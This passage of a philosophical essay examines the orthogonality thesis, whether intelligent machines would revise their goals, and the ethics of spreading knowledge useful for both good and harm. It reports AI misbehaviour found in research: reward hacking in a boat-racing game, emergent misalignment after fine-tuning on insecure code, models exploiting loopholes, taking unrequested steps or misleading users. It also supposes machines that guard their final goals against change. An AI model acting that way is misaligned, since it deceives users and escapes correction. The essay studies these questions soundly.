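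Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis has to accept claims he finds extraordinarily strong. They must believe that, for some goal, a human society could not build an efficient machine with that goal even if it had a million years, huge resources and every reason to try. They must also believe that no kind of training or evolution could produce one.

These claims sound less extraordinary to someone who already has a reason to think that such a machine can't exist, just as nobody could build a perpetual motion machine in a million years. So the list shows how much an opponent has to explain, but it doesn't prove that an explanation is impossible. One item is also weaker than it looks. Armstrong thinks an opponent must say that a society couldn't achieve the goal even if it badly wanted to, and he suggests that a threat could motivate a society. But people who make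 paperclips to avoid being killed want them only as a means to survive, so their success wouldn't show that anyone could have paperclips as a final goal.

His argument from human variety is simpler. People have been saints, serial killers and enthusiastic spectators at public executions, and very able scientists have been everything from kind to vindictive. If we could build a machine as intelligent as a human being, perhaps by copying someone's brain, we could presumably give it any goal a human being has had. This is good evidence that an agent with ordinary human intelligence can have terrible goals, but weaker evidence about machines far more intelligent than any person, which might think of considerations that no person has.

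Armstrong warns only that people who build machines can't rely on a machine's intelligence to make it behave decently. They will use particular methods and have particular goals in mind, and they may well succeed in making a machine that does behave decently.

### Could the machine think again?

People sometimes ask themselves whether their goals are worth having, and change them. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that a machine with greater abilities than ours should be able to do the same. By this reasoning, if a person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up, a machine built to make paperclips could give up its goal too.

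Müller and Cannon criticise a common argument that intelligent machines might destroy humanity. Its first premise is that machines may become far more intelligent than people and escape our control. Its second is the orthogonality thesis. They think the first premise is about *general* intelligence, which includes everything people can do with their minds, such as thinking about ethics, while the second is about *instrumental* intelligence, or skill at reaching whatever goal an agent has been given. If so, the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses, and its conclusion doesn't follow.

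Müller and Cannon say that anyone defending the argument would have to claim that very intelligent machines couldn't reflect on their goals, could but wouldn't, would reflect but never revise them, or would revise them but not act on the new ones. They find all four claims implausible because human beings do reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, accepts that a highly intelligent machine could reflect on its goals and would act on whatever goals it ended up with. He isn't sure how often it would reflect, but he thinks it would hardly ever revise its final goal, because it would judge any change by the goal it already had.

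Suppose the paperclip machine considers replacing its goal with protecting ecosystems. Because it still wants only paperclips, it judges each goal by how many paperclips would result. Keeping its current goal would nearly always produce more. Bostrom gives the same reason for expecting most intelligent agents to protect their final goals.

There are exceptions, because a machine can sometimes serve its current goal by adopting a new one. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine that wants to protect ecosystems captures the paperclip machine. It offers to make 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if its prisoner adopts the new goal, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the prisoner refuses. The prisoner works out that accepting will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. Bostrom mentions another case, in which an agent adopts the final goal of keeping its promises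 so that others will trust it enough to make deals. A machine could acquire a morally better goal in this way, although for a reason that has nothing to do with morality.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't rise above its narrow outlook and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström replied that a machine that did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. But if any agent that changes its mind on reflection must have had a different goal all along, then no observation could count against the claim that agents keep their final goals. Hume's followers can explain away any new desire in much the same way.

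Häggström's argument about the standard of comparison doesn't depend on that reply, but it applies only to a machine with one clear final goal that governs every decision, including decisions about its own goals. People aren't like this. Häggström suggests that we change our goals because we are confused about what we want, and Bostrom says something similar. A machine could also be confused, or have several conflicting goals. Learning more might then strengthen some of its goals and weaken others, as it seems to have done for the students who bought fewer burgers.

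Häggström shows that a machine able to think about ethics could still have no reason of its own to give up its goal of making paperclips. This is enough to defend the orthogonality thesis, which claims only that such a machine is possible. Müller and Cannon could still be right that many intelligent machines would reconsider their goals.

### Does learning about the world involve learning to be moral?

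Peter Railton suspects, in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), that moral learning is hard to separate from other learning. His first example is a baby, who depends on the people around her and so has to learn to predict them. At first she may assume that others are like herself, but her predictions improve as she learns that they want and know different things. She comes to see social situations from points of view other than her own, much as an animal looking for food learns a map of the area that doesn't depend on where it is standing.

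Railton thinks machines might pick up what matters morally through the same sort of general learning. Their moral sensitivity might then be so mixed up with their other abilities that nobody could remove it without damaging them. A programmer who thinks of ethics as a set of rules added at the end would expect to be able to delete those rules without breaking anything else.

Railton's evidence comes partly from psychopaths. He cites research in which they had serious problems with attention, self-control and foreseeing bad results, even for themselves, although fiction often portrays them as brilliant planners. He admits that Machiavellian people can be intelligent and successful, but argues that they take advantage of communities that more cooperative people have built, and that a group made up entirely of such people would be bad at gaining knowledge. Similarly, if every self-driving car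 kept its driving data to itself to get ahead of the others, they would all learn more slowly than if they shared it.

Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals but not from moral reasoning. A machine might write the best ethics papers in the world and still have no wish to act on their conclusions. This is a good answer to anyone who expects moral understanding to make a machine good, but it doesn't fully answer Railton, who means a capacity to respond to what matters morally as well as to recognise it. If machines could learn about people only by also coming to give weight to people's interests, their goals would improve as they learned.

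Railton's evidence doesn't establish this, though. A single fault in the brain might make someone both callous and impulsive, and a machine need not have that fault. The example of the cars shows that a machine benefits from sharing information, so even a selfish machine has a reason to share. Armstrong notes that an agent skilled at cooperation would stop cooperating once doing so no longer served its purpose. Railton's view is best read as a reason to expect that many intelligent machines would be moral, and he doesn't claim that all of them must be.

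### Could moral facts move the machine?

Another objection combines three philosophical views. If moral realism is true, there are moral truths for the machine to discover. If people can know these truths, a far more intelligent machine would presumably know them too. If motivational internalism is true, judging an act right would give the machine at least some motive to do it. Häggström set out this argument in 2018, and Dung discusses it in detail.

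Dung reports that among specialists in the foundations of ethics who answered the 2020 survey of philosophers, 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41 per cent favoured internalism. But the argument requires both views to be true, and Dung thinks that realists are more likely than other philosophers to reject internalism.

Conditional versions of internalism apply only to certain people and might not apply to a machine, so Dung considers the strictest version. He argues that even this version only limits what we call a moral judgement, and doesn't imply that amoralists will start to care about morality. If a machine gave a flawless argument against killing people and then turned them into paperclips, a strict internalist would conclude that it had never really judged killing to be wrong. Dung remarks that this conclusion isn't comforting, since the machine would kill people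 all the same.

An internalist might answer that such a machine doesn't know that killing is wrong, so it isn't as intelligent as we supposed. This may be true in one sense of "intelligent". But Bostrom had already allowed that an agent might lack whatever ability it needs to fully grasp moral facts and still be superb at prediction and planning. Such an agent could be capable of turning people into paperclips despite its moral ignorance.

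Dung concludes that critics of the thesis would instead have to show that a machine can't acquire certain abilities unless it has certain final goals.

### Do knowledge and values develop together?

Francis Heylighen argues in the preprint *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that knowledge and values evolved together because both helped living things survive. An animal that spits out a bitter berry is reacting to an unpleasant taste, but the taste also works as a prediction that the berry may be poisonous. Animals mostly notice what could help or harm them and ignore nearly everything else.

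Heylighen thinks that any intelligence has to ignore nearly everything. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game lasts 60 turns, there are about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible games, more than anyone could check. Ordinary life has far more possibilities than chess. A machine that tried to work out how every possible action would affect the number of paperclips would never make any. To act at all, it needs values to decide what is worth considering.

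Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict the next words in a text by training on an enormous amount of human writing. Heylighen argues that they pick up human values along with knowledge. If the text so far is "Killing innocent people is", a model will probably continue with "wrong", because most writers would. If asked to design a paperclip factory, it won't suggest using people as raw material, because nothing it has learned makes that a plausible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models.

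Heylighen is surely right that an intelligent agent can't consider everything, but what it finds relevant doesn't have to be morally good. A burglar pays close attention to which windows are open. A machine that wanted paperclips could likewise learn to notice whatever had led to paperclips before. Chess programs can't examine every possible game, so they learn which positions are promising, and their only goal is to win. Heylighen would answer that such shortcuts work only in narrow areas. That may make a paperclip machine hard to build, but it would also make it hard to build a machine with any other single overriding goal, good or bad.

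Crime novels and histories also contain many plans for murder and theft, which Heylighen says are rare in human texts. A model that predicts text well has to be able to continue both a poisoner's letter and a doctor's. He accepts that people can ask language models to help with crimes, and that developers therefore have to train the models to refuse. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's knowledge can't be separated from its values.

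### What current systems show

Dung finds some support for the orthogonality thesis in reinforcement learning, a common way of training machines. The system tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for some results, and adjusts itself to get more reward. The designers choose what to reward, and the same methods work for a very wide range of choices, including bad ones. In a boat-racing game, for example, one system learned to go round in circles hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race, because this earned a higher score.

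Dung acknowledges that nobody knows whether such a wide range of rewards could also produce a machine with the broad abilities of a superintelligence. It is also debatable whether a system's reward is the same as its final goal, though Dung thinks the two are close enough if having a goal just means behaving in a certain pattern.

Language models give some evidence on the other side, because larger ones seem to agree more with human moral judgements. In 2025, Muhammad Shahrul Zaim bin Ahmad and Kazuhiro Takemoto published a study in which they asked roughly fifty models whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Among models that anyone can download, the larger ones gave answers closer to those of most people. Newer versions of a model did not consistently give closer answers than older ones.

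Myers and Everett think larger models agree with us more mainly because developers deliberately train them to. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to give answers that people approve of and to refuse harmful requests. Myers and Everett may be right, but they didn't test this explanation. Larger models are also better at predicting what people write, and that alone might bring their answers closer to ours, as Heylighen would expect. Researchers could find out by comparing large and small models before the extra training.

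An agent's answers to moral dilemmas are a poor guide to its goals. The psychopaths in Cima's study judged dilemmas much as other people do. A model could predict which pedestrian most people would spare without having a goal of protecting pedestrians.

In another experiment, described in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's language models, on 6,000 examples in which the answer gave the user code with security flaws and didn't mention them. When asked about other subjects, the retrained model sometimes recommended that machines enslave people or gave dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, and the original model never did. A model trained on similar code also didn't give such answers when the users in its training examples had asked for insecure code for a class on computer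 security.

Later experiments produced similar changes by training models on bad medical or reckless financial advice. Researchers at OpenAI found that a little further training on good examples could largely reverse these changes.

These results partly fit the orthogonality thesis, since the retrained model presumably kept most of its knowledge of the world but behaved much worse after training on a few thousand examples of insecure code. They also give Railton and Heylighen some support. If a model's knowledge and values were completely separate, training it to write insecure code should have changed only its code, but the model began to behave badly in many other ways. Perhaps it had learned from human writing that people who secretly sabotage their clients' work tend to be unpleasant in other ways too. That would explain why the class on computer security made a difference, since a teacher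 who asks for faulty code isn't doing anything wrong.

Developers also test whether their models do what people ask and no more. In 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 misled users less than half as often as o3, an earlier model. Anthropic reported that year that Claude Opus 4 exploited loopholes in programming tasks much less often than its predecessor, but was more likely to take bold steps that nobody had asked for. The companies were testing their own products, and have released several more models since. But their reports show that a more capable model can stay within its instructions better in one respect and worse in another.

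### Do people expect intelligent machines to be moral?

In nine preregistered studies with a reported total of 3,895 participants, Myers and Everett tested whether people infer that a machine is moral from its intelligence. In one study, British participants read about either a machine called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Some read that experts had found the machine or man extremely intelligent, and others read the opposite. Participants expected the intelligent man and machine to be more moral than the unintelligent ones.

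Other participants first read about an unintelligent Tom or OmegaAI, then about a scientific breakthrough that made him or it vastly more intelligent. They rated Tom and OmegaAI as more moral after the breakthrough, and the increase was larger for OmegaAI.

"Moral" could mean knowing what is right or wanting to do it, so Myers and Everett then asked about each separately. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goals someone has, which is close to Bostrom's definition. Participants expected a more intelligent machine to understand moral rules better, which is reasonable. But they also expected it to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. When they compared the machine before and after a breakthrough, the expected increase in caring was large (1.07 standard deviations, against 0.56 for Tom).

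The size of the effect may depend partly on which machines people compared. Participants may have rated a very unintelligent machine low on kindness because it didn't seem to want anything. If they rated the intelligent machine higher, some may have done so partly because it seemed capable of having motives, and not only because they expected its motives to be good. A study that compared a fairly intelligent machine with a brilliant one would be a better test.

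In the last study, people said directly how they thought the breakthrough would change the machine. On average, they expected it to become more moral and trustworthy, but also more dangerous. These answers are consistent if people thought a more intelligent machine would probably mean well, but could do much more harm if it didn't.

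## Is it good to spread knowledge when people's goals differ?

A pharmacology textbook is useful to both doctors and poisoners, and its publisher can't sell it only to doctors. If the amplifier claim is right, the book makes all its readers better at whatever they were already trying to do. Whether the world is better off with the book then depends on how many readers are poisoners and how much harm a poisoner can do compared with the good a doctor can do.

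### Persson and Savulescu's argument

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that it could be dangerous to make people cleverer without also making them morally better. They were writing about *cognitive enhancement*, which means improving people's memory, attention or reasoning. Schools already do this, and drugs or genetic changes might one day do much more. *Moral enhancement* means improving people's character, which for Persson and Savulescu is mainly a matter of making them more altruistic and more just. The philosopher John Harris, who disagreed with them, sets out their argument in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011). In outline, it goes like this:

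1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. As science progresses, small groups and even single people become able to harm millions, for example with biological weapons. Cognitive enhancement would speed this up.
3. Even if only a tiny fraction of people want to do such a thing, a population of billions will include some of them, unless moral enhancement becomes very widespread.
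4. Nobody knows how to improve people's morals that much, and nobody is likely to find out soon.
5. So scientific progress is bad in one respect, and cognitive enhancement makes it worse in that respect, until people find and use effective moral enhancement.

Some simple arithmetic shows why the number of people with dangerous knowledge matters so much. Suppose one person in a million would kill everyone if he could. If ten people picked at random have the means, the chance that at least one of them is such a person is about 1 in 100,000. If a million people have the means, the chance is 63 per cent. Moral enhancement would have to be very thorough to make up for this. If it made half of the would-be killers harmless, the chance would fall only to 39 per cent, and if it made nine-tenths of them harmless, to about 10 per cent. (People who work with dangerous viruses aren't a random sample,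 since most of them want to prevent disease and their employers check them, so the real chances should be lower.)

Persson and Savulescu stress in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2013) that "bad in one respect" doesn't mean bad overall. They later speculated that technological progress did become bad overall around the middle of the twentieth century, when it gave people the power to destroy all life on Earth, and that it will stay bad overall as long as people can't handle that power responsibly.

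### Is it easier to do harm than good?

Anyone who drives through a city could kill several people by steering into a crowd, but most people never get a chance to save several lives at once. To save lives, you have to be there when something threatens them and be able to stop it. As a counterexample, Harris cites Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who helped stop a man from blowing up an airliner in 2009. Persson and Savulescu reply that such opportunities are very rare.

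Giving to charity is a harder case for them, because many people in rich countries could save hundreds of lives this way. They answer that this is possible only because the world is so unequal and other people have already built good charities. For a fair comparison, they say, we should imagine a world without police but with "harm agencies" that kill people for a small fee. This would be a fair way to compare people's natural powers to harm and to help, but a publisher deciding whether to print a fact has to think about readers in the actual world, which has charities and police.

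They also claim that killing someone does more harm than saving her does good. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if you remove one card but stays up only if nearly all the cards stay in place. Someone who kills a ten-year-old girl takes away her whole future. Someone who pulls her out of a pond protects her from only one danger, and many other things must go right for her to reach eighty. So they think her rescuer can't take credit for all the years that follow. But this conflicts with their own definition of a benefit as making someone better off than she would otherwise have been. If the girl would have drowned and instead lives to eighty, her rescuer has given her seventy years, as many as a murderer would have taken.

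The house of cards analogy works better as an argument about repeated attacks. Harris says that if a madman can destroy the world with a doomsday machine, someone else can save it just as quickly by killing him. Persson and Savulescu reply that another madman may try tomorrow. If defenders have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each attack, they have only about a 37 per cent chance of stopping a hundred in a row.

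Harris's other example is vaccination, which can keep saving lives indefinitely. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the World Health Organization's final campaign against it took from 1967 to 1977. Persson and Savulescu point out that someone who released a modified smallpox virus in every major airport could kill as many people much faster. They add that doing harm takes less knowledge than preventing it. Colonists spread smallpox by handing out infected blankets, while protecting people required a vaccine.

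But if doing harm takes so little knowledge, more knowledge may not add much to it. Colonists who had no idea what a virus was could spread smallpox, and what doctors later learned about the disease mostly helped to prevent it. So even if it is easier to do harm than good at any given time, the ability to do good may grow faster as people learn. Other facts add more to the ability to do harm. For example, only someone who knows a good deal of genetics could make the virus deadlier.

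### A model with a hundred people

Suppose that out of 100 people, 99 each do 1 unit of good and one does 50 units of harm. The table shows what happens if they all learn something that makes them more effective.

| | Good | Harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone learns anything | 99 | 50 | +49 |
| Good and harm both double | 198 | 100 | +98 |
| Good grows 1.5 times, harm 2.5 times | 148.5 | 125 | +23.5 |
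| Good grows 1.5 times, harm 3 times | 148.5 | 150 | −1.5 |

If knowledge increases good and harm at the same rate, it multiplies the net result, so spreading it helps only when that result is already positive. Suppose 98 of a hundred people each do 1 unit of good and the other two each do 50 units of harm. The net result is 98 − 100 = −2, and doubling everyone's effectiveness makes it −4.

If knowledge increases harm more than good, it can make things worse even when nearly everyone means well. Suppose it multiplies good by 1.5. The net result falls below the original +49 if harm is multiplied by more than 1.99, and becomes negative if harm is multiplied by more than 2.97. Between these two figures, people still do more good than harm, so a society might think the knowledge had been good for it even though it would have been better off without it.

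The model leaves out defence, such as police using their knowledge of poisons to catch more poisoners. In the last row of the table, if the 99 use what they have learned to prevent half of the harm, the net result is 148.5 − 75 = +73.5, so it is better to spread the knowledge.

The effect of moral enhancement also depends on whose character it improves. If the harmful person becomes harmless, the net result in the last row rises from −1.5 to +148.5. If he stays as he is and the other 99 each do a fifth more good, it rises only to +28.2. This is a problem for any voluntary scheme, because someone who wants to kill millions of people is unlikely to ask for a drug that would remove that desire. In a 2008 article, Persson and Savulescu supported making moral enhancement compulsory if it ever became possible.

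Some great harms come partly from the 99 well-meaning people themselves. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* lists nuclear and biological weapons as threats that people created on purpose, but traces others, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, to people not bothering to change their behaviour. Discoveries that make travel cheaper may lead well-meaning people to do more harm, while discoveries about clean energy may lead them to do less.

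Nobody knows the true values to put into a model like this. Human extinction has never happened, so nobody can estimate from experience how much a particular discovery raises the risk of it.

### Would it be safer to slow down?

Improving people's morals with drugs or genetic changes would take a lot of research. Fenton argues in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010) that this creates a dilemma for Persson and Savulescu. If scientists go on making discoveries, they may help a few people destroy the world, but if they stop, they will never find the treatment meant to make people safe.

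Persson and Savulescu reply that they never asked anyone to stop. They think moral enhancement is urgent, so holding up the science that might produce it would make no sense. They want both kinds of enhancement, with some of the research aimed at improving people's morals. Their position is consistent, but dangerous discoveries may still come long before a moral treatment does, and they admit that finding one may take too long. *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* notes that hopes for such a treatment rest on a few studies of drugs such as oxytocin and propranolol.

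Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2022), suggest first giving cognitive enhancement to scientists who study moral enhancement, under careful regulation. Once these scientists had found a safe and effective moral treatment, other people could have cognitive enhancement too, but only if they also accepted the moral treatment. This would reduce the number of clever people with bad aims, if regulators could control who got the drugs. That may be difficult, since students already take attention-deficit drugs without a prescription to help them study.

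A post on an Oxford ethics blog, *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to be desirable* (2014), objects that people whose own morals need improving would have to design any moral enhancement scheme, and their faults would affect its rules. This is a good reason for care, but it doesn't show that the scheme would fail. Flawed people have also designed courts and constitutions, and some of these restrain their designers fairly well.

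Fenton also thinks Persson and Savulescu underestimate what science can still do for people. In 2008 they compared scientific progress to a lottery that it would be "almost crazy" to enter, with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of winning a little. They thought the prize was small because "our" quality of life is already high. Fenton replies that many people live with disease, disability or failed harvests, and have much more to gain. A 2 per cent chance of a cure might well be worth a 1 per cent risk of death to someone who is dying. Harris similarly argues that people would suffer and die during any delay.

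In 2011 Persson and Savulescu replied to Fenton that even a very slight risk of a major catastrophe deserves special weight. But this doesn't settle whether to speed science up or slow it down, because ignorance can lead to catastrophes too. Fenton's example is climate change, which cleverer scientists might find a way to reverse. Someone who gives extra weight to the risk that a terrorist will release a new virus should do the same for the risk that a natural virus will spread before there is a vaccine.

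### Could knowledge itself make people better?

Harris argues that moral enhancement has to consist largely of cognitive enhancement, because a lot of wrongdoing comes from false beliefs and poor reasoning. He thinks education can defeat racism, one of his main examples, and that only a minority of people are still virulently racist. Facts can change what people try to do, as they did for the villagers who planned to drown a supposed witch. If learning had an even chance of making the harmful person in the model harmless, the expected harm in the last row of the table would fall from 150 to 75, and spreading the knowledge would again be worthwhile.

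Persson and Savulescu agree that facts help against racism but don't think facts are enough. They suspect that many people's tolerance is superficial and disappears when resources are short, and they mention the killings in the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. They also point out that Harris himself says people are bad at doing what they know they should. Teaching such people what is right won't help, because they already know it.

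Their two examples aren't clear evidence against Harris, because false beliefs played a part in both places. Before and during the killings in Rwanda, for instance, radio broadcasters told Hutu listeners that their Tutsi neighbours were plotting to enslave or kill them. Some listeners may have killed because they believed this, while others probably wanted an excuse.

They also cite an estimate by the psychologist Steven Pinker that if the wars of the twentieth century had killed as large a share of the population as wars in a typical tribal society do, about two billion people would have died in them instead of 100 million. If Pinker is right, people became much less likely to kill each other while their knowledge grew enormously, and without any moral drugs. Stronger governments may explain this better than knowledge does. Persson and Savulescu reply that weapons are now so powerful that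 one outbreak of violence could kill everyone.

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo shows how both sides can be right. In 1993 its members sprayed what they thought was deadly anthrax from a roof in Tokyo, but they had used a harmless strain that vets use in vaccines, and nobody is known to have died. In 1995 they released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. They might have killed far more in 1993 if they had known more about bacteria, but many of them might never have joined if they had known more about their leader, who claimed supernatural powers and predicted the end of the world. Whether more knowledge would have made the group more or less dangerous therefore depends on which facts its members learned.

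Stronger moral motives can also do harm if people's beliefs are false. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) distinguishes making people morally better from just making them more motivated to be moral. If the villagers had been given a drug that made them care more about their children, but hadn't been told about typhoid, they might have drowned the old woman sooner.

Harris also objects that moral enhancement would take away people's freedom to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu answer that morally enhanced people would act for the same reasons as the kindest people do now, and nobody thinks kind people are less free because they can't bring themselves to be cruel. If freedom instead requires that nothing fully determines what people do, then no drug could be completely effective on free people, and they could still do wrong. In *Enharrisment* (2016), Persson and Savulescu argue that an imaginary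 "God Machine" that took away people's freedom wouldn't count as moral enhancement, but might still be justified, because freedom isn't the only thing that matters.

### Can we separate the two kinds of enhancement?

Persson and Savulescu's warning applies to cognitive enhancement without moral enhancement. Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014), doubt that the two aims can be separated so easily. They say cognitive enhancement aims at a good intellectual life, which takes more than knowing many facts. Their example is Derek, who spends nearly all his time memorising sports statistics. He knows more facts than most people, but he neglects his friends and can't make everyday decisions. He lacks wisdom, which most philosophers who write about it consider incompatible with wickedness. So anyone who really aims to improve Derek's mind must also aim to make him a better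 person.

They also argue that moral enhancement has to improve people's thinking. Persson and Savulescu want people to feel gratitude and anger when these are appropriate. But you have to judge that someone has done you a favour to feel grateful to her, or that she has wronged you to feel angry with her. A man who often misjudges what others have done will be angry with the wrong people, however strong his sense of justice.

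Persson and Savulescu can accept much of this. They say that education can improve people morally, and that altruism includes the ability to imagine what it is like to be someone else. But they say it also requires concern for that person, which imagination doesn't guarantee. The argument about wisdom, like Aristotle's account of practical wisdom, doesn't apply to all knowledge. A terrorist who takes a pill to remember his chemistry can build a bomb without being wise.

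Carter and Gordon's practical advice, which doesn't depend on these definitions, is to ask about an enhancement's effects rather than whether it is "moral" or "cognitive". For example, is it likely to lead people to treat each other better, and does it increase the risk that someone will create or use a destructive technology? A scientific journal could ask the same questions about an article before publishing it.

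### Helping institutions make better decisions

Organisations also have aims, and can be good or bad at achieving them. Some people in the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, try to improve how governments, companies and charities make decisions. A *value-neutral* project offers better tools, such as a method for combining forecasts, to any institution that wants them. A *value-oriented* project either helps only institutions whose aims are already good or tries to improve an institution's aims.

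One rough way to compare these approaches is to multiply how good an institution's aims are by how well it makes decisions. Suppose a vaccine charity scores 4 for its aims and 2 for its decisions, so it does good worth 8. A cigarette company scores −3 for its aims and 5 for its decisions, so it does harm worth 15. A course that raises both decision scores by 1 adds 4 to the good the charity does and 3 to the harm the company does. Raising the score for aims by 1 would be worth 2 at the charity but 5 at the company, because the company is so good at getting what it wants. (It would probably also be much harder to do there.)

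An institution's real aims may differ from its official ones. A health insurer may say it exists to keep people well but make most of its decisions to increase its profits. If so, better decisions will mostly raise its profits. Some well-meaning groups are so incompetent that they achieve the opposite of what they intend. If an animal charity's campaigns only annoy people, it might do more harm by switching to a more important cause.

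Most institutions don't want to hurt anyone, and many help others while pursuing their own interests, as a bakery does. This is a reason to favour value-neutral projects, but a few very harmful institutions could outweigh the good done by many bakeries, just as one person can outweigh 99 in the model. Similarly, a voting system that reflects voters' wishes more accurately will also give them more of the bad things they want, such as cheap meat from factory farms.

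Another argument for value-neutral projects is that well-meaning institutions may benefit most from general tools, even if anyone can use them. People usually hear about new methods from colleagues and friends. If the inventors of a forecasting method mostly know people at charities and public health agencies, those organisations may adopt it long before an arms dealer hears of it.

To model this, we can treat the hundred people as institutions and suppose that a tool multiplies good by 1.5 and harm by 3 wherever an institution adopts it. If 80 per cent of the well-meaning institutions adopt it and the harmful one has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, the expected net result is +8.6, far below the original +49. If the harmful one has only a 20 per cent chance of adopting it, the expected result is +68.6. The tool is worth offering to everyone if that chance is below about 40 per cent.

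We don't know whether it would be lower. Many harmful companies adopt new methods quickly, while many charities are slow to do so. Harmful institutions may also gain more from a good forecast because they are willing to act on it in ways that others would rule out. If so, teaching the method to chosen institutions would be safer than publishing it, at least until someone has checked who is using it.

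Choosing well-meaning institutions doesn't remove the risk either, because someone else may take them over, as the Germans took over the Dutch population registers.
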